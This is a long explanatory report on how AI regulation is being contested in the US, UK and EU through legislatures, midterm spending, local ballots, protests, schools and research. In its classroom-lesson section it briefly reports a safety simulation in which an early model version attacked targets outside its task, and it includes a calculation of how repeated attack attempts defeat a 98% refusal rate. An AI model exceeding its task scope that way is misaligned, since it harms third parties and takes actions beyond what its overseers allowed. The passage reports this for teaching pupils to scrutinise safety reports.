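In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have stopped the states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, so opponents could not use the 60-vote rule to block the ban. Senators changed the ban so that states that regulated AI would instead lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

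Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reported that the moratorium's opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety online. She briefly agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender, that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quoted Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, calling the compromise "Section 230 on steroids," a reference to the federal law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

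The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so at around 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025).

That margin makes the moratorium look much less popular with senators than it was. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, and that Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. The contest was probably over a handful of senators, since the Republicans had 53 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and four Republican defections were enough to defeat the moratorium if the Democrats held together.

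Both sides named outside pressure as a reason for the result. Cruz blamed "outside interests" for opposing his deal. Blackburn said they had been unable to find a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that she also mentioned her work with parents. The Consumer Federation of America claimed in its *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) that its members and many others had called their senators, but it gave no figures.

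The evidence that pressure defeated the moratorium is therefore strong, but much of the pressure came from officials who were protecting their own powers. Ordinary callers may have helped, particularly by making a vote for the moratorium look risky. They would have had a much harder time if 17 governors from the party that controlled the Senate had not also opposed it.

Defeating the moratorium let states keep legislating but created no new protections. The moratorium's supporters soon looked for other ways to stop the states. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

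### What the governors signed

Newsom's academic advisers published their report in June 2025 and recommended whistleblower protections and more transparency. Wiener used their ideas in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Under the law, the largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

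Encode and Economic Security California Action pressed for SB 53 as they had for SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules. SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown switch requirement and its liability for disasters. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. A developer can therefore comply by writing a modest safety plan and keeping to it.

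Two years of campaigning best explain why California had a bill, SB 53, to sign. Industry opposition better explains what the bill left out, since companies had fought hardest against liability and the new law did not include it. Newsom could also claim that his advisers had given him a sounder basis for a law, and their report did recommend much of what SB 53 contains.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the RAISE Act without vetoing it. The bill, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed the legislature in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of serious disaster, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups opposed it, while more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign it unchanged.

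Hochul signed in December, but only after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend the law later, a common arrangement in New York. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and the state's financial regulator gets an office to oversee them. The parents had to settle for a different law from the one they had asked for because Hochul could have vetoed the bill, and a bill's supporters have little choice but to accept changes when the alternative is to start again.

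Illinois then went further than California in one respect by requiring independent audits. An audit can reveal that a developer has broken its own safety plan, which the state would otherwise learn only from the company or a whistleblower. Audits can strengthen a weak plan only if the law also sets a standard for the plan.

### Votes against money

Congress can replace all these state laws, so both supporters and opponents of regulation spent heavily on the November 2026 midterms. Most of the money came through two networks of super PACs and related groups. These figures are from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of the races involving Leading the Future were still undecided.

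| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter rules for AI | Light federal rules |
| Well-known backers | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

Leading the Future gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. A group that backs likely winners will have a high success rate even if its money changes nothing, so these wins don't show that voters preferred candidates who opposed strict regulation.

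Suppose that a network's advertising has no effect on who wins. A network that backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance can still expect about 43 wins out of 48, or 89%. One that backs 17 candidates in even races can expect 8 or 9 wins, or about 50%. These odds are invented, but the results are close enough to the real ones to show that a win rate is very weak evidence of influence.

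Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, is a real example of the same problem. It claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

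The AI networks mostly avoided close general elections. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to those races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, where each party picks its candidate. This was a sensible use of money, because in a safe seat the primary often decides who goes to Congress. A network that helped someone through a hard primary therefore deserves some credit for that candidate's large victory in November.

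Public First's success rate also depends on when it is measured. When CNBC looked at the primaries, the group's candidates had won 10 of its 11 races, or 91%, but by November the rate had fallen to 59%.

A candidate's victory is also weak evidence of what voters think of AI. The networks' ads rarely mentioned AI and instead dealt with issues such as immigration and health care, according to Political Bytes' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* (2026). In Illinois, some ads praised Democrats for voting for the Affordable Care Act.

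Winning candidates also do not always agree with the groups that paid for advertisements supporting them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then backed the kind of state AI rules the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, called for federal "guardrails".

### What the Bores race showed

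The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Bores's defeat is poor evidence that the industry can punish a legislator for writing an AI law, or that its money beat public opinion. Together, the two networks spent almost twice as much supporting him as opposing him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted regulation had another candidate to choose. The result is also poor evidence that Public First's money helped Bores.

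Such spending could still discourage other legislators. A state politician with ambitions for Congress now knows that sponsoring an AI law may attract $8 million of hostile advertising, and she can't be sure anybody will spend as much to defend her. But two politicians who wrote strict state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help: Wiener, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law.

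The race also hurt the winning side. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI employees protested strongly after Bores lost, before Brockman cancelled his second donation. In October, the investor Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said he would give it no more money. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

In the final weeks before the midterms, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million trying to keep the Republican Darline Graham in her South Carolina Senate seat. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Trump had carried the state by 18 points two years earlier.

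Public First's leader, Brad Carson, cited the result as proof that supporting data centres can't help a candidate. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats did well across the country that night, including in Texas. Stan cites a *Fortune* tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. The candidates' party probably mattered more than AI, because if voters had mainly been judging candidates on AI, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done noticeably better than those backed by its rival.

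Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and the November results give little reason to revise that finding.

### Whose money was it?

Technology money also paid for much of both sides, so the contest was not quite one between the public and the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to Public First's super PACs. The company barred the group from spending its donation on elections, but the donation could still free other money for that purpose. Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

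Anthropic would have to obey any law that Public First helped to pass, so its support is not simply an attempt to burden competitors. But a company that already does expensive safety work gains if its rivals have to do the same. People who wanted AI development stopped, or taken out of private hands, had no comparable fund. Public First's victories therefore show that a legislator who supports regulation can find wealthy allies, but they are much weaker evidence of what citizens could have achieved without such allies.

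Money spent on safe seats may also buy access to lawmakers. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the offices were told that the people attending were donors, members of Congress and senior staff were available three to four times as often. Such access is especially valuable to a group that mainly wants to prevent a law, since it needs only enough senators to sustain a filibuster. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

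Investigations face fewer obstacles than legislation because once a party controls a committee, it can call hearings and demand documents without 60 votes or the president's signature. Senator Edward Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Hearings could reveal a good deal about how developers make safety decisions, even if Congress never passes a frontier AI law.

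### Where voters made the rule themselves

Voters have restricted data centres directly through local ballots. In most of these votes, the text on the ballot became the rule if a majority approved it. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that new limits won in 40 of 41 local measures on 3 November, and Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) gives Ballotpedia's figure of 46 out of 47 for the whole year. The three lists differ in what they include, but the last two show nearly the same success rate.

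The one clear exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the city approved very large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. By contrast, about three-quarters of voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, supported outright bans.

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures. It also quotes an estimate from Data Center Resistance that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. That figure should be treated with caution because the group campaigns against the projects. But even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, the companies and their allies spent far more and still didn't get the results they wanted.

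The residents had advantages that AI safety campaigners usually lack. A data centre is in a particular place, and the people nearby expect it to bring noise, water use or higher electricity bills. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. Hardly anyone feels a comparable everyday effect from the risk that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon.

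Many of the new rules are also fairly limited. Some apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and some moratoria last only 180 days. National Law Review adds that state law often protects projects that already have approval, and that existing data centres may become more valuable because they will face less new competition. The article was written for developers and investors, who would welcome these conclusions, but its economic argument is plausible.

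A company refused permission for a data center in one town can build it in another. If enough towns refuse, expansion may become slower and more expensive, which could delay the training of larger models. But no town can use a planning rule to make a developer test a model or report an accident.

### A few hundred people in the street

Marches address the dangers of frontier AI more directly. Yeni Şafak reported that Pause AI UK led hundreds of people through London in November 2026 to demand tighter regulation and a pause in developing advanced AI. In February, more than 300 people had marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, calling on the heads of the leading companies to support a pause publicly.

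On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to enikos.gr. The organisers, a movement called Stop The AI Race, wanted the United States and China to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human mental abilities. They had timed the protest for the week before Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, and had announced rallies in about 20 cities. A treaty would answer the objection that a country which stops alone will fall behind, but no single legislature can deliver one.

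These are small crowds. Campaigners often cite research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth concluded from it that no campaign had failed after 3.5% of the population took an active part, which in Britain would be about 2.4 million people. The figure is a poor target for AI campaigners because the research was about movements that wanted to overthrow a government or win independence. Changing one law should need far fewer people, though nobody knows how many.

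There is better evidence that protest can change ordinary politics. Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held across the country on 15 April 2009. Where it didn't rain, more people attended, Republicans won more votes in the following year's elections, and local members of Congress voted more conservatively. Because the weather that day had nothing to do with an area's politics, this is good evidence that the rallies themselves made a difference. But the Tea Party had several hundred thousand people at its rallies and a major party to join, and AI campaigners have neither.

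Tactics also matter. Omar Wasow found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while violent protests in 1968 pushed white voters toward the Republicans. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found that people who read about disruptive actions, such as blocking a highway, felt less sympathy for the protesters' cause. These readers thought the behavior was immoral, so they identified less with the protesters.

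Yet disruption gets into the news much more easily than a peaceful march of 300 people. In a later study by some of the same researchers, one group's radical tactics increased support for a more moderate group in the same movement, apparently because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. A blockade outside an AI company might therefore hurt the group that organises it and help another that is quietly meeting legislators. This isn't a good reason to recommend a blockade, because the experiments measured attitudes only over a short time and a real blockade could get someone hurt.

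Employees have also spoken out in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Politicians can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology, but employees can't make a government act any more than the marchers can. They have more influence over their employers, as OpenAI found after the Bores race.

### Promises without a law

The US government's main response to the alarm of 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI firms signed on 29 September, five weeks before the midterms. Most Americans had told pollsters they wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, but the accord is voluntary and lets the firms bring in their own auditors.

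The timing of the president's safety accord with AI companies makes it likely that public concern had some influence, since a president gains little from announcing safety promises that nobody wants. But several company heads had been asking for common rules, which could explain the accord equally well. A firm that claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it would run some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. However, the president appoints the commission's leaders, and they would have to decide to sue a company that had joined his accord.

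The European Union chose a binding law after a similar argument. In November 2023, during negotiations over its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of legal duties. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. Researchers and civil society groups wrote open letters in reply, and the European Parliament refused to accept codes of conduct alone. The deal reached in December made developers of the most powerful models legally responsible for assessing and reducing serious risks.

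The Parliament had voted for duties on such models in June, so the open letters probably did not create its position, though they may have helped its negotiators hold out. More importantly, the Act could not pass without the Parliament's agreement, so campaigners had an ally that three large governments could not ignore.

British campaigners have persuaded many parliamentarians but have no ally with that kind of power. Before the 2024 general election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. It won a large majority, and the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim more vaguely. By autumn 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill.

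UK ministers have been under pressure to regulate AI. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns about the risk of human extinction from AI, spent months briefing MPs and peers individually. By December 2025, more than 100 of them had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. But in February 2025 the *Guardian* had reported that ministers were delaying legislation partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, which disliked regulation. A backbench MP can complain about the delay in a debate or ask a minister to explain it, but neither forces the minister to act.

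Backbenchers can also introduce bills, but the Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for them, and opponents can often block a bill by talking until time runs out. To pass one, ControlAI's supporters would need the government to give it time, or the backing of enough Labour MPs to make refusing politically risky for the government. Ministers can wait, because the next general election does not have to take place until 2029.

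## What can teachers, schools and universities contribute?

Many first-time voters in Britain's next general election are still at school. Their teachers can help them judge what ministers and companies tell them about AI. Schools also choose which AI products children use in class, and a school system that refuses a product costs its maker money. University researchers can test what companies claim, and publishing a bad result can embarrass the company.

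### What pupils learn about who governs AI

International bodies have written several frameworks to help schools teach AI literacy. They cover in detail how to use and evaluate AI, but contain much less about how to take part in decisions about it.

UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, launched one AI competency framework for students and another for teachers in 2024. The New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers* lists ethics and a "human-centred mindset" among the student framework's four core competencies. The other two are AI techniques and the design of AI systems. Each competency has three levels, and one of the resulting twelve blocks is about citizenship. The framework for teachers is mainly about using AI well in their own work.

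In June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, presented the final version of the AILit Framework, which covers AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that more than 2,000 people commented on the draft. The framework contains 19 competences, such as deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer and choosing the right tool for a task. At the advanced level, pupils also examine how companies build AI to serve particular interests and identify policies that would limit its environmental harm.

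None of the 19 involves taking part in governing AI, for instance by finding out which official is responsible for a rule or commenting on a draft law. In one exercise, pupils run a public awareness campaign, but it is about a topic such as food waste or safe bicycle routes, and they use AI only to help produce the material.

The OECD also runs PISA, a test of 15-year-olds that lets governments compare their school systems. The 2029 round will cover more than 90 countries and economies, according to ACER, the Australian organisation that will run it, and will include media and AI literacy. *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, recommends giving half the test time to evaluating and creating content and dividing the rest among three other competences. One of these is called "participate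 and collaborate", but it mostly means behaving well and working with others online.

| Framework | Main subjects | Closest it comes to governance |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, for students | Human control, ethics, techniques, design | One block of twelve on citizenship |
| AILit Framework | Checking answers, creating, choosing tools, improving designs | Identifying policies on AI's environmental effects |
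| PISA 2029, first draft | Finding, evaluating and creating digital content | Citizenship as one of five purposes for test tasks |

Lund and Teel (2026), two information scientists at the University of North Texas, criticise this imbalance in their July preprint *AI Literacy*, calling participation in governance the "most neglected" part of the subject. They looked at UNESCO's student framework, the joint framework from the Commission and OECD, and those of the US Department of Labor and Penn State University. In their view, all four train people to be careful consumers of AI who have no part in shaping it.

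The three frameworks in the table largely support Lund and Teel on governance, although UNESCO's citizenship block is a partial exception. Their claim that none of their four frameworks deals substantively with the politics of training data is less convincing. Under the final AILit Framework, pupils learn that developers may have obtained data without consent, and that the people who label it work under unequal conditions around the world. Lund and Teel cited only a World Economic Forum (2025) article about the draft of this framework, which may explain the mistake.

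They also say that the institutions behind AI literacy curricula are typically the ones that build AI. None of the bodies that published their four frameworks trains frontier models, but the Commission and the OECD had help from CodeAI (formerly Code.org), a charity whose donors have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A simpler explanation for the gap is that these frameworks have to suit very different countries, including some without free elections. Schools in democracies have to be careful too. In England, the law forbids them to promote partisan political views. A teacher can still explain how a bill becomes law and let pupils decide whether they support it.

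### A legal duty to train staff

The EU has also put AI literacy into law, for a narrower purpose. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has applied to organisations that supply AI systems or use them at work. The original text required them to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI for the job. A hospital would have to train the nurse who uses a diagnostic system, but not the patient whose scan it analyses.

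The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). In May, before legislators adopted the law, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that negotiators had softened the AI literacy duty from "ensure" to "take measures to support", but it had not confirmed the wording against a final text. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the amended Act, says the new law rolled back nothing already in force.

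If both are right, employers still have a duty, but a weaker one. The practical difference may be small, because the original duty only required their best efforts. It would matter most when staff still can't use a system safely after training. An employer with a duty to ensure literacy has to explain why, while one with a duty to support it might only have to show that it offered a course.

The think tank interface says there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires, although nearly a quarter of European workers already use AI in their jobs.

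### Does knowing more make people better judges?

One reason to care about AI literacy is that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it, as Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. People in four surveys had expected the opposite. The link appeared in data comparing countries and in six further studies. In one of these, American students who understood AI less were more likely to use it for their coursework.

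People who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. They welcomed it for reasons other than thinking it more capable, more ethical or less of a threat to humanity. Explaining how AI works might therefore make it less appealing. In the abstract Longoni posted, the researchers suggest that companies may benefit from aiming products at people with low AI literacy and keeping an "aura of magic" around AI. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) asks readers to consider when exciting consumers becomes misleading them.

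These findings provide little evidence about whether literacy makes people better at checking developers. Someone can find a chatbot magical, use it every day and still want strict rules for the company that made it. The link also comes from comparing people who already knew different amounts about AI. They may have differed in other ways too, such as age or interest in technology, so the link can't show how a course would change anyone's mind.

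There seems to be no published trial of whether teaching people about AI changes how they judge its most serious risks, or makes them more likely to contact a legislator or join a campaign. A trial could test this by giving a course on AI to people chosen at random and comparing them with people who were not given it.

The most closely related evidence is discouraging. In 2025 Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave a short text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails to a randomly chosen group of the high school students in their study. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students accepted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time overall, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. Those who had read it were also more likely to ignore correct suggestions. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without helping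 them tell good advice from bad.

Practice may work better. In a 2022 study, Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested six lessons on "lateral reading" with 499 American high school students. Lateral reading means leaving a website to find out what other sources say about it. Students who took the lessons became better at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes.

Even when students learn the material, they may not change their views or act on it. Donald Green and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 59 high school classes, with more than 1,000 students, to either an enhanced course on constitutional rights or their normal civics lessons. Students who took the enhanced course knew more about civil liberties but were no more likely to support them.

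A much larger effort, by a group of American schools built around citizenship called Democracy Prep, did change behavior. The schools admit pupils by lottery, so researchers compared applicants who won a place with those who didn't, and estimated that the schools raised voting rates by about 12 percentage points. But those pupils had years of civic education, and a few lessons about AI can't be expected to have nearly as large an effect.

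### One lesson with a safety report

The AILit Framework includes a good starting exercise, in which pupils read model cards and discuss what each AI system is suitable for. Model cards are short documents that describe how a system works, its training data, its intended uses and its limits. Older pupils could do the same with the safety report that a frontier developer publishes with a new model, and look for what the report leaves out.

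The teacher picks about four pages, since the whole report may run to hundreds. Working in pairs, pupils look for answers to five questions.

- Which dangers did the company test for?
- Who ran the tests?
- How many times did they try to make the model misbehave?
- What result would have stopped the release?
- Has anything gone wrong since?

If the pages don't contain the answer, pupils write "not stated" instead of guessing. The teacher, who has read the rest of the report, can tell them whether the answer is elsewhere in it.

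Suppose a company reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests. Pupils can work out what happens when somebody keeps asking. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and the company may close the account. Pupils should see that the number of attempts matters as much as the percentage, and can check whether the company reported it.

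Next, they look for what outsiders have published about the same model. A class studying GPT-6 Astra could find the British AI Security Institute's simulation, in which an early version of the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task, and check whether OpenAI's report contains anything similar. Finally, each pair chooses the omission that matters most, writes one question about it and decides whether a company, a regulator or a legislator should answer.

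The lesson trains pupils to notice missing evidence, which is harder than spotting a false statement because nothing on the page looks wrong. But pupils who only learn to find fault may also stop believing sound reports, a risk that Puppart and Aru's trial revealed. The teacher should therefore have them sort the omissions by whether the company had a good reason for them. A company is sensible to leave out instructions for an attack and can't report an accident it hasn't discovered, but it would find it hard to justify leaving out the number of attempts.

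Few teachers have been trained for this. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues acknowledge that many schools lack devices and other resources, and that many teacher training programmes don't cover media literacy thoroughly. The lesson needs only photocopies and one computer, but the teacher must understand the report well enough to choose which pages to copy.

### Schools as customers

School systems can pressure AI companies more directly by deciding what to buy. New York City's school district, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in January 2023. It lifted the ban four months later, and its chancellor wrote that the initial caution had overlooked AI's potential. Such a ban does little to keep pupils away from a chatbot, because they can still use it at home. A district has more influence before it signs a contract, when it can insist that the company doesn't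 train models on pupils' work, sets age limits and reports failures promptly.

Companies can weaken that influence by giving their products away. In November 2025 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for American schoolteachers, free until June 2027. A teacher who signs up may never involve the officials who would have negotiated a contract, and the school may depend on the tool by the time the company starts charging. Schools can still say no. According to Rowe, the final framework treats refusing to use AI, or limiting its use, as a choice that can be responsible and informed.

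These decisions affect how companies treat children but not how they train their next model, because schools buy finished products and even a large district provides a tiny share of a frontier developer's income.

### Who pays to train the teachers?

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with money from three AI companies. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI promised $10 million, including $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic offered $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years, so the total of $23 million comes to less than $60 per teacher.

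The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said the union had approached the companies because nobody else was helping teachers with AI. It required that educators design and lead the training, that the union own the materials, and that teachers be able to use tools from more than one company. These protections make it difficult for a donor to turn a workshop into a sales pitch for its own product.

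Critics object that the companies are buying access to future customers through people pupils trust. The union's conditions don't fully answer this, because a course can be fair to every company's chatbot and still assume that teachers should use one. The donors also have little reason to pay for lessons on whether governments should restrict them, and if Tully and colleagues are right, a course that made AI seem less magical could lose them users. Funders of journalism can similarly influence which subjects get covered.

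The content of a course is better evidence of bias than its funding. Microsoft hosts a module for educators, *Understand the AI Literacy Framework, in partnership with ISTE+ASCD*, which teaches them to settle who is responsible for a decision before they choose a tool, and to plan a safeguard. The module is not an advertisement, but its four objectives are all about how a school handles AI, and none is about what a developer owes the public. A company could fund many honest courses like this and leave teachers no better prepared to question it.

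The union could reduce the problem by publishing its agreements with the companies and all its course materials. It could also use members' dues to pay for the lessons on regulation, so that no donor could threaten to withdraw the money. Public funding would be better still, though a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not be neutral either.

### Research that companies do not control

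University researchers have already made AI companies fix a product. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photographs. The software was wrong far more often about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a few months later and added two more companies.

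| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

If the whole industry had simply been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have done about as well as the other companies on the second test. They did worse, so public criticism probably caused much of the others' improvement. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's software earlier, and it may have started out worse.

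Buolamwini and Gebru needed only products that anyone could buy and a set of photographs. Research on frontier models is much more expensive, and universities have fallen behind. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. When the University of Bristol's publicly funded supercomputer, Isambard-AI, opened fully in 2025, it had more than 5,000 specialised chips, while xAI was already using around 200,000 at one site.

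Many academics also receive money from the companies. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) studied computer science departments at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The comparison is harsh, since tobacco companies were hiding a known danger and AI companies often publish their own warnings. But a researcher who hopes for another grant may choose a question that the company would like answered, even though the grant doesn't dictate the result.

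Access to the models may be a bigger problem than money. Testing a model costs far less than training one, but the company that developed the model decides who may test it and can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Facebook said they had broken its privacy rules. In 2024 more than 300 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to punish researchers who test their models in good faith.

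Researchers can study open-weight models without asking permission, because anyone can download and run them. This is good for learning how models fail in general, but it can't show whether a particular closed model is safe. The outside groups that have examined OpenAI's safeguards can learn much more, but they needed OpenAI's permission to do so.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can obtain internal data from the largest online platforms to study the risks those platforms pose to society, even if the company would prefer to keep the data private. The AI Act gives academics no comparable right to examine frontier models, but it lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access for them. University researchers could therefore examine a model without the company's invitation if the Commission appointed them.

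## What happens when ordinary citizens are asked to deliberate on AI?

In 2026 the European Commission sought advice from about 150 randomly chosen people, who discussed AI among other subjects. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they came from all 27 member states, took part in three sessions over three months and made 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy.

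The Commission's panel was a mini-public, which gives participants time and evidence that an ordinary poll doesn't. Participants in mini-publics on AI have mostly made sensible recommendations, but examples of those recommendations changing a decision are much harder to find.

### From a lottery to an official reply

Mini-publics go by many names, including citizens' assemblies, citizens' panels and deliberative polls. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes using them to decide how organisations may use people's data. It notes that some have just 15 members, who meet for a day or two. A national assembly may have 100 or more and meet over several weekends. Most mini-publics follow roughly the same steps.

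1. The organisers invite a large random sample of people, then hold a second lottery among those who accept. They adjust the second lottery so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and social class.
2. Members learn about the subject and question speakers with different views. In a well-run assembly, people from several sides of the argument check that the evidence is balanced.
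3. Members discuss the evidence in small groups. A facilitator keeps the discussion on the subject and stops anyone from dominating it.
4. Members write recommendations and vote on them.
5. The body that convened the group publishes a reply, if it has agreed to, saying which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.

The second lottery matters because most people decline the invitation. For Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households and chose 110 members from the 1,748 people who volunteered. They could correct for too many graduates or too few young people, but they could only choose from people willing to give up several weekends to discuss climate change.

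The size of the group also affects who is represented. If 5% of the population has a certain disability, a simple lottery for 11 places has a 57% chance of choosing nobody who has it (0.95¹¹). For 99 places, the chance is 0.6%.

### Voting on one another's statements

Assemblies are expensive, so some organisers use online opinion mapping instead. The best-known tool is Polis, which is free and open-source. The organiser posts a question and some opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass". They can also write statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. The software then groups participants who voted alike.

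Voting on Polis is much quicker than deliberation. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session lasting about four minutes. Only about 8.5% are known to have returned for a second session, though Polis may have counted some returning participants as new people. Polis results therefore mostly reflect first reactions.

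Polis lets thousands of people take part, and organisers can combine it with an assembly. Austria's 2022 climate assembly ran alongside five Polis conversations that involved more than 5,000 people.

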